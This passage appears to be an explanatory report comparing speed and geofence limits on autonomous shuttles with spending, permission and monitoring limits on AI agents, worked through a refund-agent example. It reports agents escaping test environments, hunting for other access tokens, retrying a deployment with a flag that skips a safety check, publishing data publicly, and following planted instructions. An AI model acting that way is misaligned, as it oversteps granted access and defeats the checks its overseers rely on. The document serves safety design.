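Anthropic also lists actions that auto mode stopped inside the company. In one long session, the agent had queued deletions that would have ended training jobs on hundreds of GPUs. Such cases show that the limit sometimes prevents real damage. The list resembles a shuttle attendant's log of interventions, and it would be more informative with a count of the dangerous actions that auto mode did not stop.

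### After agents left their test environments

In 2026, OpenAI and Anthropic both disclosed that AI agents had left test environments and reached other systems. In August, OpenAI announced tighter sandboxes, network access and permissions across its research systems, and paused its largest planned reinforcement learning run, according to eWeek's *OpenAI Overhauls AI Safety Controls as Models Reach ‘Critical’ Cyber Threshold* (2026). Constellation Research's *OpenAI* adds that the company planned to reduce privileges and expand monitoring of long sessions.

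The changes also included isolating models from the internet, continuous security testing, and stronger sandboxes for jobs that run untrusted or model-written code. According to Constellation Research, OpenAI added a monitoring system that runs at every token (a word or part of a word) the model produces and escalates concerns.

Cutting models off from the internet is the simplest kind of context cap because it removes a whole class of actions. Monitoring is more like having an attendant aboard a shuttle, since it prevents harm only if someone or something steps in soon enough. The PocketOS deletion took nine seconds, which would leave a person almost no time to respond to an alert, so protection against quick, irreversible actions has to be in place before the agent acts.

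OpenAI tested new monitoring for long-running agents by recreating a small set of internal cases in which a model had pursued misaligned actions. The new safeguards caught considerably more of those actions than had been caught before, and OpenAI judged the ones they missed to be of low severity. Because OpenAI already knew how these cases had gone wrong, the test is better evidence that the safeguards catch known kinds of failure than that they would catch new ones.

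## How should a software agent's limits be set in light of the shuttle record?

Anyone who gives an agent access to payments has to choose its limits before there is much evidence about how it will fail. The shuttle trials can guide that choice where a limit on software works the same way as a limit on a vehicle. Several limits do, but agents also fail in ways that vehicles don't.

### What carries over from the shuttles

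A limit on severity works even when the system makes a mistake. A shuttle doing 12 km/h is unlikely to injure a pedestrian seriously, whether its lidar missed the person or its software misjudged the distance. Similarly, a payment system with a $100 limit on refunds rejects a $900 refund whether the cause was a forged receipt, a misread order or a fault in the model. Severity limits are a good place to start because nobody has to predict the agent's errors to set one.

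People also tend to set the domain too wide. The Gothenburg project did so twice, and the planners in Fairfax chose streets the shuttle couldn't handle alone. PocketOS's access token was far broader than the job required. An agent's domain is easier to widen than a shuttle's, because a manager can extend an agent's access by changing a setting, while a shuttle operator has to map new streets and often apply for a permit. Nagaraj and Lee (2026), in *Agentic AI Systems and Financial Stability*, compare unused permissions to a bank's off-balance-sheet commitments, such as credit lines that customers haven't drawn on. Both seem harmless in normal times but add to the losses under stress.

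When a limit causes needless stops, people work around it, both on shuttles and with software agents. Attendants on the Fairfax shuttle learned to brake before the software could. Anthropic reports that 62% of Claude Code users have skipped its permission checks or told it to stop asking about shell commands. It also says that constant permission requests were pushing engineers at one customer, Gusto, towards bypassing the checks entirely.

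A human fallback has to be able to take over in time. The Las Vegas attendant saw the truck coming, but his controller was in a closed compartment. For agents, *Agent Reliability Profiles in Financial Services* proposes measuring how long a person takes to acknowledge a request for help, how long they take to gain competent control, and what the agent does in the meantime. An agent that issues 10,000 refunds a day around the clock issues about 70 in ten minutes, so it should stop issuing them while it waits for an answer.

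### Where the comparison breaks down

Speed is unusually useful to limit, because a faster shuttle does more harm when it hits something. Software has no single quantity like this. Nagaraj and Lee, who work at the Federal Reserve but write in a personal capacity, multiply the probability of a harmful action by its severity and its reach, much like the harm formula used here for shuttles. They argue that the result can't be a single number, because there is no defensible way to convert between a lost dollar, an exposed customer record and a breach of the rules. Each kind of harm therefore needs its own limit.

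A simulation in *Insuring Every Action* (2026) shows how little a single cap may achieve. Its customer-service agent handles refunds, a goodwill coupon, an address change and a request to delete an account. A fixed cap only reduced the average loss from $302 to $287. A budget based on each action's risk allowed slightly more agent activity and reduced the loss to $147. The simulation also counted the cost of refusing legitimate requests, which many safety tests leave out. It covered only five scenarios, so its exact figures shouldn't be used to set real budgets.

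Some damage also can't be undone. Nagaraj and Lee prove that when harm is irreversible, only preventing the action can satisfy a strict limit on catastrophic losses, however much is spent on detection or recovery. Their proof depends heavily on the assumption that human review can't intercept the action. That assumption doesn't always hold, since an attentive clerk can stop a payment before it leaves. But the paid testers in Anthropic's experiment refused so few dangerous commands that the assumption was close to true there.

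A shuttle can estimate its distance from a geofence in metres, but a software agent's boundaries usually aren't places. Whether a refund request concerns "faulty goods", for example, depends on what the customer's message means. Even a robot's boundary can depend partly on rules. *A Three-Layer Probabilistic Assume-Guarantee Architecture Is Structurally Required* (2026) gives the example of a robot that can physically cross a crowded hospital corridor, although hospital policy forbids it at certain hours.

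Attackers can shape what an agent sees, so its error rate can jump when someone finds wording that misleads it. A shuttle's error rate last winter is a fair guide to next winter, because snow doesn't change in response to how the shuttle handles it. A boundary check is harder to fool if it relies on data the attacker can't write. AWS's *Why Policy in Amazon Bedrock AgentCore chose Cedar for securing agentic workflows* describes a discount rule that takes the customer's tier from a login token, which the model can't alter. The order quantity comes from the model's request, so the rule can reject a quantity outside the permitted range but can't establish that it is correct.

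One fault can also repeat thousands of times. On 1 August 2012, a faulty software update caused the trading firm Knight Capital to send more than 4 million orders to the market in 45 minutes while trying to fill 212 customer orders. Knight lost more than $460 million, according to the US securities regulator (SEC, 2013). Automated emails about an error had gone out before the market opened, but nobody acted on them. Knight had set thresholds for its total exposure, but its controls could not block orders that exceeded them. The program was a conventional order router, so this danger comes from speed and repetition and doesn't require a language model.

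Several agents can make the same mistake at once. In *The Irreversibility Budget*, Mohammadi (2026) simulated fifty purchasing agents, each with a cap of $50,000 per order, at a company willing to risk $250,000 a day. When a price alert prompted them all to buy, every order stayed within its cap, but the total risk averaged 2.4 times the company's limit. With 1,000 agents it reached 48 times the limit, partly because the limit stayed the same as the number of agents grew. Mohammadi also examined AgentDojo records and found that a single planted instruction led an average of 84% of the agents that encountered it to take the same external action. Adding agents therefore does little to spread the risk when a single message or a shared model can lead most of them into the same mistake.

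Finally, a shuttle behind a parked van waits, but a capable agent may look for routes its designers missed. Anthropic describes one agent that hit a login error and began searching the computer for other access tokens. Another, whose deployment failed a safety check, tried again with an option that skips the check. A third couldn't upload a report to an internal drive and tried to publish it on a public site instead. Anthropic attributes such behaviour mostly to overeagerness to finish the job. Shuttle designers could confine a vehicle by controlling its one path, but an agent's designers have to limit an outcome however the agent reaches it. If a shop caps refunds, the agent might still issue store credit or split one large refund into several small ones.

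### Exact rules and cheap tests

Limits on software also have advantages that shuttle planners lacked. *Policy in Amazon Bedrock AgentCore is now generally available* (2026) describes a service AWS released in March 2026. The service checks each of an agent's tool calls against written rules, and always gives the same answer to the same request with the same facts. One rule can allow refunds below $500, and another can forbid refunds more than 90 days after the order.

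Software can also determine what a change to the rules would newly permit, as in Progent. In one AWS example, a rule blocks bulk discounts on limited-edition products, and an administrator adds a condition so that it applies only to orders of more than 200 items. The analysis shows that this loosens the rule, although the longer version looks stricter, because a discount on 73 limited-edition items would now be allowed. By contrast, nobody in Gothenburg could have calculated which new traffic situations a change of route would bring.

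Testing a software agent is also cheaper than testing a shuttle. A company can replay a month of past refunds without sending any money. If the agent handles 10,000 refunds, which it can do in a day, without making a particular error, the rule of three puts the rate of that error below about one in 3,300, with 95% confidence. The company still has to know which refunds were correct, and past cases don't include new kinds of attack.

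An exact rule may also fail to cover what its owner had in mind. AWS's *Temporal policies* describes rules that can keep a running total, such as the amount an agent has refunded. Each total covers only one session, and the calling program chooses the session's identifier. If a shop opens a new session for each customer, 10,000 sessions could each stay within their limit while the daily total has no limit.

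A limit may even appear to be in place without being enforced. *Bounded Loops* (2026), a paper about provable spending limits for agents, reports that its own system was not enforcing one, although everything an operator could inspect looked correct. Asking which test would fail if someone deleted the enforcement exposed the fault. The SEC criticised Knight for a related weakness in its reviews, which had mostly listed existing controls and confirmed that they worked as intended, with too little attention to what would happen if the order router malfunctioned.

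The case for exact software limits is therefore strong for amounts, accounts and access, which a program can compare directly, but much weaker for boundaries that depend on meaning or intent.

### An illustrative refund agent

Suppose an agent handles 10,000 refunds a day for an online shop. All the figures in this example are invented. The agent's domain is routine returns, and 2% of requests fall outside it. It makes errors in 0.2% of cases inside the domain and 5% outside, and each error costs $400 on average. The expected daily loss in dollars is

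$$(9{,}800 \times 0.002 + 200 \times 0.05) \times 400 = 29.6 \times 400 = 11{,}840$$

The outside cases are 2% of the work but cause about a third of the loss.

The shop considers two limits. A boundary check would catch 80% of the outside cases and send them to staff. A $100 limit would send every larger refund to staff. The table assumes that staff make no errors and that an error costs the shop no more than the amount refunded.

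| Limits | Agent's errors per day | Average cost of an error | Expected daily loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 29.6 | $400 | $11,840 |
| Boundary check | 21.6 | $400 | $8,640 |
| $100 limit | 29.6 | At most $100 | At most $2,960 |
| Both | 21.6 | At most $100 | At most $2,160 |

The $100 limit saves much more than the check, because two-thirds of the errors happen inside the domain and the check isn't designed to catch those. The limit also reduces the check's savings from $3,200 a day to at most $800.

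The check also creates work. If it flags 3% of ordinary cases by mistake, staff receive

$$200 \times 0.8 + 9{,}800 \times 0.03 = 160 + 294 = 454$$

cases a day, and about two-thirds of them are false alarms. At three minutes each, that is nearly 23 hours of work. With the $100 limit in place, the check would pay for itself only if staff time cost less than about $35 an hour, unless it also prevented harm other than lost money.

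Tired reviewers would reduce the benefit further. If staff caught only 13.6% of the errors in the outside cases they received, the same rate as the testers in Anthropic's experiment, the check on its own would save about $435 a day instead of $3,200.

The $100 limit also sends work to staff. Suppose the company normally pays 10,000 refunds a day, averaging $40 and totaling $400,000. If their sizes follow an exponential distribution, with many small refunds and a few large ones, about 8% exceed $100, so staff would handle about 820 a day. A $200 limit would reduce this to about 70 but could double the cost of each error. Either limit should apply to the total for an order, because otherwise the agent could pay $400 as four refunds of $100.

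So far the example has treated errors as independent. Now suppose a software update makes the agent pay refunds on orders that don't exist. The shop's daily limit is $480,000, 20% above its normal total. If all the normal refunds also go through, the shop can lose $80,000 to the fault before the halt. That is 37 times the expected daily loss with both limits in place.

For a fault that continues until the limit stops it, $80,000 is the minimum. If the shop has paid *R* dollars in normal refunds by the time of the halt, then

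$$\text{loss before the halt} = 480{,}000 - R$$

A sudden fault halfway through the day could lose about $280,000, and one at the start of the day could use up nearly the whole $480,000. Using up the full amount would take at least 4,800 false refunds under the $100 limit, which the agent could issue in eight minutes at ten a second.

A shorter period reduces the largest possible loss. If refunds are spread evenly over ten hours, an hourly limit of $48,000 would cap the loss at that amount, as long as someone stops the agent before the next hour begins. A busy hour after a holiday might trigger the limit when nothing is wrong. The daily limit is still necessary because a slow fault or a patient thief could stay below the hourly one. *AI Governance for Institutional Readiness in Finance* (2026) similarly recommends a ceiling for each action and a rolling total for agents that issue refunds.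 It also recommends monitoring the total across all agents that share a model.

The system has to count each refund before paying it. In Mohammadi's simulation, a circuit breaker halted the agents after losses reached a limit. Losses exceeded the limit by only 3% when the breaker received loss data instantly, but reached 2.2 times the limit when the data arrived late. A shared budget that reserved the expected loss before each purchase prevented the overshoot, but it blocked 86% of the purchases prompted by the price alert. It also depended on good estimates, and losses exceeded the limit in 32% of runs when the estimates were half what they should have been.

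### Setting the limits and widening them

The shop should first define the domain in terms its software can check. "Routine returns" is too vague. A better definition might be a delivered order less than 90 days old, from a consumer account, with no earlier refund. The software should take these facts from the shop's records, not from the customer's message.

Some cases will need a person's judgement even if they meet every condition or miss one by a day. For example, a customer may have missed the deadline because the shop delivered late. *Designing Value-Aligned Traffic Agents through Conflict Sensitivity* (Rakow, Collenette and colleagues, 2025) proposes that designers specify in advance which conflicts between values a vehicle may resolve and when it must transfer control. The shop could similarly list the exceptions that only staff may grant.

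Next, it should choose a safe stop for each kind of action, because halting everything can do harm of its own.

| Action | Safe stop |
|---|---|
| Look up an order | Stop and report what is missing |
| Prepare a refund | Leave it as a draft for staff |
| Pay a refund | Find out whether the payment went through before trying again |
| Email a customer | Hold the message for staff to send |
| Delete an account | Don't give the agent this power |

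An agent can also stop safely by giving a partial answer and marking what it couldn't confirm. Safin and Balta describe a system that matches applicants with public funding programmes. When it can't determine whether someone is eligible, it still shows the programme but marks eligibility as unconfirmed. The shop should test each stop under realistic conditions, for instance by cutting the connection halfway through a payment. It should also switch off each limit in a test copy and confirm that at least one test then fails.

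The shop then needs to measure both kinds of boundary error. Staff see the false alarms and can easily count them, but missed cases are much harder to find. In the example, 9,546 refunds a day go through without a flag, and only 40 of them are outside the domain, so a random audit of 500 would find about two. The shop should add test cases that it knows are outside the domain. With 200 of them, it could measure a catch rate of 80% to within about six percentage points.

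The choice of test cases can matter more than their number. BestHub's *Can Claude Code's Auto Mode Replace Human Review?* summarises a test that deliberately placed permitted and forbidden targets side by side. Claude Code's automatic reviewer missed 81% of the forbidden actions, compared with 17% in Anthropic's own test, and wrongly blocked about 20% of the permitted ones. The shop needs an ordinary sample to estimate its daily costs and a set of difficult cases to see how the check fails near the boundary between permitted and forbidden actions.

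Every override should be logged with the limit involved, who overrode it, why, and the result. The log should reach the people who can improve the agent, as the operators' reports did in Ruter's trial. An approved exception shouldn't raise the limit unnoticed. Mohammadi would count it against a separate, audited allowance, so that the company can see how much extra risk its staff have accepted. If staff keep overriding a limit for the same reason, the shop should either correct the limit or assign those cases to staff.

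The shop should widen a limit only on evidence it has specified beforehand. Suppose it wants to raise the refund limit from $100 to $200 and will accept an error rate of up to 0.5%. The agent could draft refunds in that range while staff decide the same cases without seeing the drafts. If the agent makes no more than eight errors in 3,000 cases, the 95% upper bound on its error rate is

$$\frac{14.4}{3{,}000} \approx 0.48\%$$

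An agent with a true error rate of 0.2% would pass this test about 85% of the time. With the exponential pattern, the shop would receive about 750 such refunds a day and could finish in four days. Gathering comparable evidence about the Las Vegas shuttle's injury rate would have taken decades.

Passing the test does little to rule out a rare fault that repeats, so the hourly and daily limits should stay where they are. The shop should also change only one limit at a time.

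The evidence also expires. *Agent Reliability Profiles* lists changes that normally void a claim about an agent, including a new model, a more consequential type of action, and the removal of a critical control. The claims in its two worked examples expire after a month even if nothing changes. If the shop replaces the model a week after raising the limit to $200, it should return the limit to $100 until the new model has passed the same test.
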